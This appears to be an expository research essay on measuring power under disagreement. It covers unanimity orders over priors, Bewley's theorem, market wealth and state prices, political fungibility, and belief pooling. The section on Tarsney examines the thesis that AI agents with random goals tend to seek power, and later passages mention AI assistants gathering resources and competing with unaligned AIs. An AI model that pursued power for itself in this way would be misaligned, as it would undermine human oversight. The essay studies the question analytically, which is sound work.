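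Adding a judge can remove comparisons from the order but never add any. A third judge, Cara, whose probability for green is 0.6, removes none. Her value for any holding is halfway between Ada's and Ben's, so whenever they both prefer one holding to another, she does too. The same preference holds for any judge with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9. A judge outside that range can break an agreement. For example, Ada and Ben would both give up one green unit for ten blue ones, but a judge who gives green a probability of 0.97 would refuse.

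A single agent can also have a unanimity order if they hold a set of priors instead of one. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002) develops a theory of such agents, named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Part of Bewley's aim was to explain his observation that betting is rare outside casinos and racetracks even though disagreement is common. If everyone had exactly one prior, people who disagreed should be eager to bet with each other. The holdings *x* and *y* in the proof above make such a bet, since two judges who each owned the holding they ranked lower would gladly swap. In Bewley's theory, two people bet on an event only if the lowest probability one of them gives it is higher than the highest probability the other gives it.

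One objection to incomplete rankings is that a person who has one can be led through a series of swaps that leaves them worse off. Suppose someone takes every probability of green from 0.3 to 0.9 seriously and owns (45, 5). They swap it for (15, 35), then swap that for (44, 4). Neither swap is between options they can rank, yet they end up with less energy under either sun than when they started. Bewley prevents this with an assumption he calls inertia, by which people leave their current position only for one that is better according to all their priors, so they would refuse both swaps. He claimed only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it.

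### When a family of functions describes the ranking

The unanimity order turns a set of priors into an incomplete ranking. Economists have also asked which incomplete rankings can be derived from some set of priors in this way. If only a few could, the unanimity order would be one of many ways to compare holdings when people disagree.

Bewley's theorem covers rankings of payoffs across a finite number of states, with payoffs measured so that each extra unit is worth the same. It assumes that:

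- the ranking is consistent, so if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, then *x* is better than *z*, and nothing is better than itself;
- getting more in some state and no less in any other is an improvement;
- if *x* is better than *y*, so is anything close enough to *x*;
- mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change how they compare;
- if some states are ruled out, only payoffs in the remaining states matter, and they compare as they did before;
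- where an event has an agreed objective probability, the ranking uses it.

The usual theory of expected utility also assumes that every pair can be compared. Bewley drops this assumption and proves that *x* is then better than *y* exactly when its expected payoff is higher under every prior in some set. The set is convex, meaning it contains every average of its members, and each prior in it gives every state positive probability. If the ranking is complete, the set contains only one prior. Hill (2016) describes Bewley's model as the benchmark of its kind. Bewley did not regard the theorem as original and credited earlier work by Aumann, Smith and Walley.

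The requirement about payoffs fits Ada and Ben only when the value of energy is proportional to its amount. Bewley's more general version drops this requirement and derives a utility function from preferences over lotteries. It assumes that people's tastes are the same in every state and that they can compare all options once they know the state, so all the incompleteness comes from uncertainty about the state. In the sun example, nobody would dispute the value of a panel once the sun had changed color.

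Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved a parallel result for disagreement about goals, which Leonetti (2022) restates in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*. Here the probabilities are fixed, and the ranking compares lotteries over prizes. The set of prizes must be compact, a technical condition that any finite set meets. The ranking may leave some pairs unranked, but it must be consistent and continuous, and mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery must not change how they rank. Under these conditions, there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery ranks at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

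For example, suppose one person values a hospital at 1, a cathedral at 0.4 and getting neither at 0, and a second person swaps the values of the hospital and the cathedral. They disagree about which building is better, but both prefer a fair coin toss between the two buildings to a 60% chance of the hospital and a 40% chance of neither. The coin toss is worth 0.7 to each of them, while the chance of the hospital is worth 0.6 to the first person and 0.24 to the second.

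The proofs use the geometry of improvements. In the sun example, the changes to a holding that Ada and Ben both welcome fill a wedge on a graph with green on one axis and blue on the other. One edge contains the exchanges that leave Ada indifferent, at 9 blue units for one green, and the other contains those that leave Ben indifferent, at 3/7 of a blue unit for one green. Someone who saw only the wedge could work out both priors, since a rate of 9 corresponds to a probability of 0.9 and 3/7 to a probability of 0.3. With more states or prizes, the wedge becomes a cone, and each flat boundary touching it corresponds to a prior or a utility function.

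The ranking only partly determines the family of judges, since adding Cara or leaving her out doesn't change the wedge. Leonetti gives the corresponding result for utilities. Two families of utilities produce the same ranking only if they become the same after rescaling, adding constants, mixing and taking limits.

Leonetti also studied lotteries with finitely many possible prizes, drawn from a set that may be infinite. If the prizes in that set can be listed one by one, every ranking that meets the conditions can be represented by a family of utilities. Otherwise, some rankings meet all the conditions but no family represents them. This limit doesn't affect a model with a finite number of suns.

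### How many numbers are needed?

Hack and colleagues define the *geometrical dimension* of a partial order as the smallest number of real-valued functions that reproduce it, meaning that one item ranks at least as high as another exactly when every function gives it at least as large a value. For holdings, this is how many figures someone must report about each one so that others can compare them figure by figure.

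Two judges need at most two numbers, however many states there are, because each judge's expected value for a holding is enough to give that judge's ranking. If their priors differ, they need exactly two, because a single number would rank every pair of holdings, including pairs on which the judges disagree. Adding a judge may require another number, but not if the new judge's prior is an average of the others'. With only two states, any finite group of judges needs at most two numbers, the expected values of the judges most and least confident of green.

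If no prior can be excluded, then for each state the set includes a judge who is certain of that state, so one holding can rank above another in the unanimity order only if it is at least as good in every state. Conversely, a holding that is at least as good in every state has at least as high an expected value under any prior. The unanimity order is therefore state-by-state dominance, and the amounts in each state are enough to describe it.

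No shorter list would work. For each state *i*, let $a_i$ be one unit in that state only, and let $b_i$ be one unit in every state except that one. Dominance does not place $b_i$ at or above $a_i$, so at least one of the functions, *u*, must give $a_i$ a larger value than $b_i$. Suppose the same function did this for two states, 1 and 2. Since $b_1$ has at least as much as $a_2$ in every state, and $b_2$ has at least as much as $a_1$, we would have

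$$u(a_1)>u(b_1)\ge u(a_2)>u(b_2)\ge u(a_1),$$

which is impossible. Each state therefore needs a function of its own. For the two suns, this makes Taylor's count of at least two numbers exact.

A vector of power can therefore have one entry per state or one entry per judge.

| | By state (green, blue) | By judge (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's holding | (45, 5) | (41, 17) |
| Ben's holding | (15, 35) | (17, 29) |

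With two states and two different priors, each column determines the other. With many states and few judges, the list by judge is much shorter but leaves out information. A newcomer with a different prior may not be able to value the holding from it, and it can't show what the owner will have in a particular state. Any judge can calculate their own value for the holding from the list by state.

A list with one number per state is sometimes shorter than a list with one number per judge. With three states, the judges' priors might form a disc when drawn on a triangle. No prior on the rim is a mixture of the others, so no finite list of judges gives the same ranking as the full set. Three numbers, one per state, still describe each holding completely, but comparing them one at a time is no longer enough to show what all the judges agree on.

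### Unknown goals under shared probabilities

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found that power can lack a complete ranking even when everyone agrees about the probabilities, if nobody knows what the agent wants. He was examining the claim, which critics including Thorstad had questioned, that AI agents will tend to seek power whatever their goals.

Tarsney represents a situation as a decision tree, in which the agent makes some choices, chance events with fixed probabilities settle the rest, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy gives a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. By his simplest definition, situation A gives at least as much power as situation B if every lottery available in B is also available in A. Free information never reduces power in this sense, because an agent that learns something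 can still act as if it hadn't. Survival usually increases power, provided that a living agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

He then asks which situation an agent with random goals would choose. He allows any distribution over goals that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities and gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. If A offers all of B's lotteries and some others, such an agent is more likely to choose A than B. If B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's set, so that A extends them in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses A and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach A.

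Real options seldom satisfy these definitions, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. To compare more pairs, Tarsney allows outcomes to be relabeled, so that A counts as more powerful if it contains a relabeled copy of all of B's lotteries and at least one other lottery. But the agent is then no longer always more likely to choose the more powerful option. In his example, B offers one lottery over three outcomes, with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). A offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns B's lottery into one of A's, so A counts as more powerful. Yet the agent prefers A only if it likes the second outcome better than the first, which is no more likely than the reverse. If the relabeled copy lies strictly inside A's set, the agent is again more likely to choose A.

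Tarsney then shows that no definition can be extended to rank every pair of situations and still predict choice in this way. The proof for three outcomes compares two situations. In one, the agent can *remove* an outcome of its choice, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. In the other, it can *boost* an outcome of its choice to probability 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please assigns utility 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third, while an agent that is hard to please assigns 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the other two.

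| | Remove an outcome | Boost an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The agent that is easy to please removes the outcome it dislikes and is certain to be satisfied. The agent that is hard to please has at most a 1/2 chance of being satisfied if it removes an outcome, so it prefers to boost its favorite. Tarsney's conditions forbid a goal distribution containing only one of these types, because it would rule out other goals, but permitted distributions can come as close to it as we like. Almost every agent therefore chooses to remove under some permitted distributions and to boost under others. A complete ranking has to put one situation at least as high as the other, and either choice fails for some of these distributions.

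Tarsney mentions one natural candidate for a single number, the highest probability the agent can give to an event, averaged over all events. An event is any set of outcomes, including the empty set and the full set. The average is about 0.69 for removing an outcome and 0.65 for boosting one. This ranks removing above boosting, but agents that are hard to please would choose boosting.

### Which of these results apply to beliefs?

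Tarsney's agents have different goals but agree on the probabilities in the tree, while Ada and Ben share a goal and disagree about the probabilities, so neither his impossibility result nor the result about two priors implies the other. His result needs a wide range of goal distributions to produce a conflict, whereas two judges are enough when the disagreement is about beliefs.

Even under his simplest definition, people with different beliefs can disagree about which of two machines gives more power. Suppose one machine lets its owner choose between heat and food if the sun turns green but delivers nothing if it turns blue, and another offers the same choice only if the sun turns blue. Either machine's owner may also choose to receive nothing. Ada thinks the sun has a 0.9 chance of turning green. For her, the green machine offers every lottery in which the chance of nothing is at least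 0.1, and the blue machine offers only those in which it is at least 0.9. The green machine's lotteries include all of the blue machine's, so it gives more power. Ben thinks the chance of green is 0.3, so for him the minimum chance of nothing is 0.7 with the green machine and 0.3 with the blue one, and the blue machine gives more power.

The disagreement disappears if heat under a green sun and heat under a blue sun count as different outcomes. Neither machine then offers all of the other's lotteries, whichever prior we use, so both judges leave the pair unranked. A plan specifies what happens in each state. If one situation lets an agent carry out every plan available in another, it offers at least the same lotteries whatever probabilities the states have. Ada and Ben must therefore both accept that it gives at least as much power, even though their beliefs differ.

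The definitions that use relabeling are harder to transfer. Tarsney can treat outcomes alike because he assumes we know nothing about the agent's goals. But treating states alike would make a green panel and a blue panel equally powerful, and neither Ada nor Ben believes they are.

Tarsney argues that incompleteness matters less near the top of the scale. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer another situation. Since small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. His results are therefore most informative about AI agents with a good chance of gaining that much power, and less informative about agents in a world where power is widely spread and pursuing it requires significant sacrifices.

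The same is true of beliefs if someone is close to absolute power in every state. Someone who owns 95% of both the green and the blue panels has an expected share of 95% under any prior. But someone who owns all the green panels and none of the blue ones has an expected share of 90% according to Ada and 30% according to Ben, so a judge confident enough of a green sun could mistake control of one state for control of everything.

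### An order first and numbers second

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) defines power so that some positions can't be ranked against each other. For example, a wealthy person who is housebound and a poor person who can move about freely each have an advantage the other lacks. The first of the definition's two layers is therefore a partial order, in which position A is at least as powerful as position B if an agent in A can bring about every future it could bring about in B. Equivalently, the agent can do at least as well in A as in B for every possible utility function.

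The second layer turns the partial order into a number, which requires a further input, such as a utility function or a goal distribution. Oberman allows any number that never falls when the set of possible futures grows, and counts POWER and empowerment among them. No such number can reverse a pair that the partial order ranks, though a crude one may produce a tie. Anything proved from the partial order alone therefore holds for all of them, up to ties. Two such numbers can rank a pair in opposite ways only if the partial order leaves that pair unranked.

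Oberman's order covers every goal but uses one model of what each action leads to, so it doesn't by itself allow for Ada's and Ben's different priors. The same two layers work for beliefs if the unanimity order comes first. Any weight on green between 0.3 and 0.9 then gives a number that agrees with every comparison Ada and Ben share. With a weight of 0.6, Ada's holding scores 29 and Ben's 23, but with a weight of 0.4, hers scores 21 and his 27. Hack and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a finite or countably infinite list of functions represents a partial order, then for any unranked pair we can choose which member to put on top and find a single number that does so while keeping all the existing rankings. Choosing between such numbers therefore requires a reason from outside the order.

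## When is wealth at market prices enough?

Market prices can supply such a reason. If people can buy and sell energy deliverable under a green sun and energy deliverable under a blue one, every holding has a market value, and anyone can calculate it without knowing which color of sun its owner expects. This is the strongest case for measuring power with one number. In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, where Taylor argued for at least two numbers, she also gave gaining money as an example of a goal that agents with very different values share.

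### Why everyone prefers more wealth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu built the standard model of such a market in the 1950s. *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing* (1964), which Arrow first published in French, extends the theory of allocating resources under certainty to subjective uncertainty, where people have only their own probabilities to rely on. People in the model trade promises to deliver a good in one state and in no other, and a green panel works like one of these promises. In *Arrow-Debreu Equilibrium* (2018), a set of lecture notes, all this trade happens at the start, before anybody learns anything about which state will occur.

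The *state price* of green energy is what one unit of it, deliverable only if the sun turns green, costs today. If $q(s)$ is the price for state *s*, someone with holding *x* has wealth

$$W=\sum_s q(s)\,x(s).$$

The owner can sell the holding and buy any other that costs no more than *W*. Economists call the set of holdings the owner can afford a *budget set*. At the same prices, a larger wealth *W′* can buy everything that *W* can, so the budget set for *W′* contains the budget set for *W*. Any agent would therefore do at least as well with *W′* as with *W*, whatever its prior. It would do strictly better if it would like more energy in some state that it considers possible, because it could buy the best holding it can afford with *W* and spend the remaining *W′* − *W* on energy in that state.

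Tarsney's simplest definition of power also depends on whether one situation offers everything that another does. Most real pairs of situations don't meet this condition, but two budget sets at the same prices always do.

This is consistent with the proof that any two different priors conflict, because in that proof Ada and Ben each had to keep the holding they chose. Ada preferred one unit of green energy to 0.6 units under either sun, and Ben preferred the reverse. If both kinds of energy cost 1 and people can trade, the single green unit is worth 1 and the other holding is worth 1.2. Ada can take the second holding, swap its blue energy for green and end up with 1.2 units under a green sun, so she now agrees with Ben. Trade would also make the AI assistant's job easier in Taylor's example, because the assistant could gather wealth without knowing which color its user expects and let the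 user choose the panels.

### What the number depends on

Ada holds (45, 5) and Ben holds (15, 35). If both kinds of energy cost 1, neither wants to trade, so these prices clear the market: the amounts people want to buy and sell match. HET Website's *Equilibrium with State-Contingent Markets* gives the general condition for two agents with different probabilities. Each agent weights the value it places on a little more energy in a state by its probability of that state. For any two states, the ratio of an agent's weighted values must equal the ratio of the prices.

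With logarithmic utility, the value of a little more energy is proportional to one divided by the amount the agent has. Multiplying this by each person's probabilities gives 0.9/45 and 0.1/5 for Ada and 0.3/15 and 0.7/35 for Ben, all equal to 0.02. Ada and Ben still disagree about the sun, but each has bought so much of the energy they expect to need that a little more of either kind is worth the same to them. Each person's holdings are worth 50 in total, so each has half the wealth.

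Now suppose Ben changes his mind and gives green a probability of 0.7, while everyone's panels stay where they are. He wants more green energy, so its price must rise until he and Ada together want exactly the 60 units that exist. Keep the price of blue energy at 1 and let green energy cost *q*. Ada spends 0.9 of her wealth on green energy and Ben spends 0.7 of his, so

$$0.9\,(45q+5)+0.7\,(15q+35)=60q,$$

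which gives *q* = 29/9, or about 3.2.

| | Ben gives green 0.3 | Ben gives green 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of green energy (blue = 1) | 1 | 29/9 |
| Value of Ada's holding (45, 5) | 50 | 150 |
| Value of Ben's holding (15, 35) | 50 | 83.3 |
| Ada's share of wealth | 50% | 64.3% |
| Ada's share of energy if green | 75% | 75% |
| Ada's share of energy if blue | 12.5% | 12.5% |

When only Ben's opinion changes, Ada's share of wealth rises from 50% to 64.3%, although she owns the same panels and they would produce the same energy under either sun.

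An agent's share of wealth is an average of the entries in its power vector, with each state weighted by the market value of all the energy in it. At the old prices, green energy made up 60% of the total value, so Ada's share of wealth was 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%. At the new prices, green energy makes up about 83%, so her large share of it counts for more. The power vector doesn't include these weights. They come from market prices and change when prices change.

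Comparing amounts of wealth across dates is less reliable than comparing shares on one date. Ada's wealth tripled from 50 to 150 if we count in blue energy, but fell from 50 to 46.6 if we count in green. Someone certain of a green sun would prefer to have her wealth at the old prices, while someone certain of a blue sun would prefer to have it at the new ones. We can use the budget-set argument to rank Ada against Ben on either date, because both face the same prices, but we can't use it to rank Ada now against Ada earlier.

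Dreze (1971), in *Market allocation under uncertainty*, also showed that state prices divided by their sum have all the formal properties of probabilities but still reflect how scarce the resource is in each state. Suppose Ada and Ben both considered the two colors equally likely, and there were 60 units of green energy and 40 of blue. Green energy would then cost two thirds as much as blue. The scaled prices would be 0.4 for green and 0.6 for blue, even though neither Ada nor Ben thinks a blue sun is more likely.

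Wealth can therefore rank two holdings in the opposite order from how everyone would rank them if they couldn't trade. At those prices, 9 units of blue energy are worth more than 10 units of green, even though both people expect more energy from the 10 green units. Someone who can trade is better off with the blue units, because they can exchange them for 13.5 units of green.

### A market for every state

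All this requires a market in each state's energy, and few such markets exist. Townsend, in *On the Optimality of Forward Markets*, noted that many authors had remarked on how few active markets there are for claims that depend on which state occurs. Catastrophe futures, whose payout depends on hurricane damage, are a partial exception. *Catastrophe Futures* (1999) describes them as a limited opportunity to bet on the level of climate change. In its scheme, people would combine such bets with insurance against the risks they would face at each level.

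Suppose the sun could also turn red, and nobody trades red energy. Carl has 60 in green and blue panels, which cost 1 each. Dora has 50 in such panels, plus equipment that would produce 10 units under a red sun. At market prices, Carl is ahead by 60 to 50, but this leaves out Dora's equipment. Someone maximizing expected energy would put all the tradable wealth into green or blue, whichever seemed likelier. Carl's position would give them 10 extra units under that color and Dora's would give them 10 under red, so they would prefer Dora's position if they thought red was the likeliest of the three colors.

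A market may not need a separate claim for each state if news arrives in small steps and people can trade a few assets between them. For example, if the sun's final color depended on two coin tosses a year apart, there would be four possible sequences. Someone who could trade two suitable assets before each toss could arrange to be paid only if a chosen sequence occurred. But if the sun could turn any of three colors without warning, people with two assets and only one chance to trade couldn't arrange every combination of payments.

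### Selling a large holding

The argument about budget sets takes prices as given. That is reasonable for someone who owns a few panels among millions, but not for Ada. At the original equal prices, her wealth of 50 should buy 50 units of blue energy, but only 40 exist.

If Ada sold all her green energy to Ben at a single price, with his probability for green still at 0.3, the price would have to fall to about 0.19 before he would buy it all. She would get 8.5 units of blue energy, for a total of 13.5. Even if she got Ben to agree to the worst deal he would accept, she would have only 20.7. Someone who wanted only blue energy would therefore do better starting with 21 units of it, worth 21, than with Ada's holding, worth 50.

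Ada's own beliefs also affect the value of what she owns. If she had been the one to change her mind, lowering her probability for green from 0.9 to 0.5, the green price would have fallen to about 0.39 and her share of wealth to 35.7%. A small owner could have the same doubts without affecting the price.

### When nobody can collect a debt

Wealth includes promises from other people, and a promise is worth its full value only if someone can enforce it. Suppose a unit of either kind of energy costs 1, and three people each have a net wealth of 50. Ewa owns 25 panels of each color. Farid owns no panels, but his neighbors have promised him 25 units of energy whatever color the sun turns. Gita owns 50 panels of each color and owes 25 units whatever the color. While the courts work, all three end up with 25 units. If the courts collapse and nobody can collect a debt, Ewa has 25, Farid has nothing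 and Gita has 50.

If people expected such a collapse, promises would become cheaper than panels. But a person who feared it more than others couldn't just buy insurance, because the claim would fall due only when nobody could make the insurer pay. Borrowing to buy panels, as Gita has done, is a substitute, but it works only if she can keep them without police protection. That may depend on guards, loyal neighbors or a remote location, which a statement of her wealth might not include.

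### What money cannot buy

In *Three Notions of "Power"*, Wentworth explains why one number works as well as it does in trade. He defines *bargaining power* as the ability to get things from others by trading. With enough traders and goods, he argues, there is usually some way to transfer a little value from any trader to any other. The problem then roughly reduces to one dimension, in which everybody has a budget and everything has a price. His example of someone with bargaining power is Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012.

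Wentworth distinguishes bargaining power from dominance, the ability to make others back down. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, received gifts and a show of submission from foreign envoys, but often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs.

Wentworth also distinguishes bargaining power from getting what one wants, and he thinks the second is not even approximately one-dimensional. In 1774 the English farmer Benjamin Jesty protected his wife and children from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, 20 years before Edward Jenner popularized the technique. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year. Doctors already sold a riskier protection, inoculation with smallpox itself, but even a king could not easily buy Jesty's method, because hardly anyone knew about it and most people couldn't tell it from the many fake remedies. For the same reason, Jesty would have found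 it hard to sell what he knew. At market prices, the king would have been far wealthier than Jesty in every state, including the one in which smallpox reached both households.

Abilities like Jesty's are also hard to exchange for one another. Someone who can prevent smallpox can't easily turn that into an ability to reverse aging. Wentworth allows that skill at solving problems nobody yet understands might be an exception, because it could carry over from one problem to the next and so form a single dimension.

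A commenter objected that dominance underlies defense, law and taxes, so it will stay crucial even among more intelligent agents. Wentworth answered that a government could enforce property rights and contracts and leave most other coordination to markets, and that people sometimes manage with norms and reputation instead. In both cases something has to enforce agreements, so wealth measures power only where that enforcement works.

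### Does politics have a currency?

Political scientists have often compared power to money, a comparison David Baldwin examined in *Money and Power* (1971). He began with an economy that has no money. If it has 500,000 resources, each has 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other resource. People avoid having so many prices by agreeing to express them all in terms of one resource. Baldwin argued that politics lacks such an agreement. Soldiers and votes are as easy to count as pigs and dollars, but there is no accepted rate for converting soldiers into votes, so measuring political power is like measuring purchasing power under barter.

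The closest thing to political money Baldwin could find was the symbols of legitimate office, such as titles, badges and uniforms. These usually work only within narrow limits, which he suspected was a good thing. In a totalitarian country, though, membership in the ruling party can give a person power at home, in stores and on the street. Money has limits too, since it won't ordinarily buy an atomic bomb or certain kinds of friendship, but economists can usually ignore these limits.

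In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin argued that we can identify a power resource only after specifying who is trying to get whom to do what. He wanted to explain why supposedly strong countries so often fail to get their way. He suggested that their resources might be wrong for the situation, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker, whereas a common explanation was that they used good resources badly. Some resources even become liabilities in the wrong situation. Nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them would surely lose.

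In Taylor's panels, players also disagree about which game comes next. A player who expects bridge and one who expects poker will value the same hand differently. If players could buy and sell hands freely, both would prefer the hand with the higher price, since they could exchange it for one that suits the game they expect. Political resources are harder to exchange, so disagreement about their value remains.

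The ensuing debate was about *fungibility*, the ease with which a resource useful for one purpose can serve another. Baldwin accepted that fungibility is a matter of degree. He ranked money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats high and hula hoops low, but thought that no political resource was nearly as fungible as money. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, traces a similar criticism to Raymond Aron's work on international relations. Aron held that economists can put competing aims on one scale because money is already a standard of value in the economies they study, and that politics has no equivalent.

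Some theorists thought this underrated the advantages of great powers. *Power and International Relations*, by Baldwin, attributes to Kenneth Waltz and to Art's *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996) the view that power becomes more fungible as a country gets more of it. Baldwin replies that a rich person can buy more than a poor one, but not because the rich person's dollar is more fungible. He is right about the dollar, but a country with plenty of soldiers, money and allies can deal with most situations without converting any of them into the others. If it is ahead of a weaker country in nearly every state of the world, comparing the two hardly requires an exchange rate.

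Guzzini also reports Art's point that leaders can sometimes roughly judge one another's capabilities, but he answers that such estimates depend on a convention among the leaders, which any of them can challenge. Market prices depend on opinions too, but someone who thinks a price is wrong can still buy or sell at it. A leader who rejects a rival's estimate of their relative strength has no comparable way to trade on it.

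Guzzini also points out a drawback of specifying power by situation. With enough separate accounts of power, it may become impossible to say who governs a country overall. Baldwin answers that analysts can define situations as broadly as their purpose requires and leave out remote ones. He quotes Harold and Margaret Sprout, who thought a military confrontation between Canada and the United States too unlikely to consider. The same approach can shorten a power vector with too many states of the world, but people with different priors may disagree about which states are remote enough to drop.

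### Comparisons that need no prices

One number also works without a market if everybody has the same prior and values resources the same way, because they all calculate the same expected utility for each holding. A shared prior alone is not enough. Suppose everyone considers the two colors equally likely and has to choose between (40, 10) and (24, 24). A person who wants to maximize expected energy prefers (40, 10), which averages 25 units. A person with logarithmic utility values (40, 10) the same as 20 units for certain, so they prefer (24, 24).

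Priors don't matter if every holding is a multiple of the same basic holding. Suppose one company owns all the panels and divides the energy among its shareholders. Someone with 30% of the shares gets 30% of the energy under a green sun and 30% under a blue one, so one figure describes their whole power vector. People certain of different colors would still rank the shareholders in the same order.

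Buyers who share a prior, have logarithmic utility and face the same prices divide their spending between the colors in the same proportions, so they can reach the same position without a company. With panels at 1 each, a buyer with Ada's prior and a budget of 100 would own (90, 10). That is twice Ada's holding, so it provides more energy than hers under either sun, whether or not anyone can trade.

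## Can everyone's beliefs be averaged into one yardstick?

Market prices give Ada and Ben one number each, but only where people can trade. Another way to get a single number is to average the beliefs themselves. A *pooled belief* is one probability distribution made by averaging several agents' priors, with a stated weight on each. With equal weights on Ada's 0.9 and Ben's 0.3, the pooled probability of green is 0.6. An evaluator can then compute Ada's expected share as

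0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%,

and Ben's as

0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 87.5% = 50%.

The shares now add up to 100%, but they no longer show that Ada's share is 75% under a green sun and 12.5% under a blue one. Someone who saw only the two scores could not tell Ada and Ben from two people who each owned half of the green panels and half of the blue ones.

### Why the average returns everyone's budget

The tie follows from the formula for an agent's share in each state, $w_i\,p_i(s)/P(s)$, in which $w_i$ is its share of spending and $P$ averages everyone's probabilities with these weights. If we use $P$ as the pooled belief, agent *i*'s expected share is

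$$\sum_s P(s)\,\frac{w_i\,p_i(s)}{P(s)} = w_i\sum_s p_i(s) = w_i.$$

The denominators cancel, and the agent's probabilities add up to 1. So pooling beliefs by spending just gives back each agent's share of spending, whatever the agents believe. If Ada became nearly certain of a green sun before she went shopping, she would buy different panels and have a different power vector, but her score would still be 50%.

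The result depends on logarithmic utility. If Ada and Ben cared only about expected energy and each bought a single color, the pooled belief would give Ada 60% and Ben 40%, although they spent the same amount.

The result also depends on the weights. With nine tenths of the weight on Ada's prior, the pooled probability of green is 0.84 and her expected share is 65%. As the weight on her prior rises from 0 to 1, her expected share rises from 31.25% to 68.75%, and it exceeds Ben's whenever her prior gets more than half the weight.

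### Weighting beliefs by influence

In the comments on Taylor's post, a reader asked what a user's AI should do if it competes with several unaligned AIs (ones that don't pursue human values) that have different priors. Christiano suggested averaging their beliefs, weighted by their current influence, and updating the weights as their influence changes. He meant this as an interim solution, to avoid losing influence before people settle on a correct prior.

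The rule is circular as a measure of power. To set the weights, the evaluator must already know a single number for each agent's influence, but the pooled belief was supposed to provide that number.

The evaluator can't escape the circle by starting with a guess and correcting it, because the corrections lead back to Ada's share of spending, which is 50%. Suppose the evaluator guesses that Ada has 80% of the influence. The pooled probability of green is then 0.78, which gives her an expected share of 61.25%. Using 61.25% as her weight gives 54.2%, and the next round gives 51.6%. Each round removes five eighths of the remaining distance to 50%, so every starting guess leads to the same answer.

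If Ada were certain of green and Ben were certain of blue, the corrections would change nothing. Ada would own all the green energy, so giving her 80% of the weight would make her expected share 80%, and giving her 10% would make it 10%. Any weight we guessed would match the resulting share, so the procedure fails completely when the disagreement is total.

### Choosing for a group

Economists have mostly studied pooled beliefs as part of the problem of choosing on behalf of a group. Harsanyi proved the basic theorem in 1955 for people who agree on all probabilities. If every individual and the group maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) proves a more general theorem, which reduces to Harsanyi's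 when there is only one state and so no room for beliefs to differ.

When beliefs differ, it seems natural to add up the utilities and average the beliefs. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, examined procedures of this kind under three conditions:

- the group's beliefs depend only on the individuals' beliefs, and its values only on their values;
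- if the individuals' beliefs are unanimous, the group adopts them;
- the group's choices are Pareto optimal, so it never passes over an option that everyone would prefer.

They proved that only dictatorial procedures for combining beliefs meet all three, meaning that one person's beliefs become the group's whatever the others think. Philippe Mongin obtained a related result in 1995. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) summarizes it as showing that if everyone maximizes expected utility and the group follows every unanimous preference, the group's preferences must be those of one member, unless all members have the same beliefs or the same utilities.

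To see why, suppose a planner's utility is *a* times Ada's plus *b* times Ben's, with neither weight negative, and the planner gives green a probability of *r*. Consider two options that affect only Ada. One gives her 1 unit of utility if the sun turns green and nothing otherwise, and the other gives her *c* units for certain. If *r* is less than 0.9, choose a *c* between *r* and 0.9. Ada prefers the green option and Ben doesn't care, so the planner should not rank the certain option higher. But the planner values the green option at *ar* and the certain one at *ac*, so it does rank the certain one higher if *a* is positive. If *r* is greater than 0.9, a *c* between 0.9 and *r* produces the opposite conflict. So either *a* is zero or *r* is 0.9. By the same reasoning, either *b* is zero or *r* is 0.3. Since *r* can't be both, the planner must ignore either Ada or Ben.

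This is the simplest case of a proof by Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* For example, a planner who uses the pooled probability of 0.6 would give Ada 0.75 units for certain when she would rather have a bet that yields 1 unit if the sun is green.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argued that a group should not always follow unanimous preferences. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back down. Call them Hugo and Ivan. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so each expects

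0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1

from the duel and prefers it to backing down. Their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. Hugo wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, and so does Ivan, so no single belief could make both of them fight.

Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*, meaning that people agree on a choice because they hold opposite beliefs and have opposite interests. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the gentlemen's agreement is no reason for the group to approve of the duel, not that the group should forbid it.

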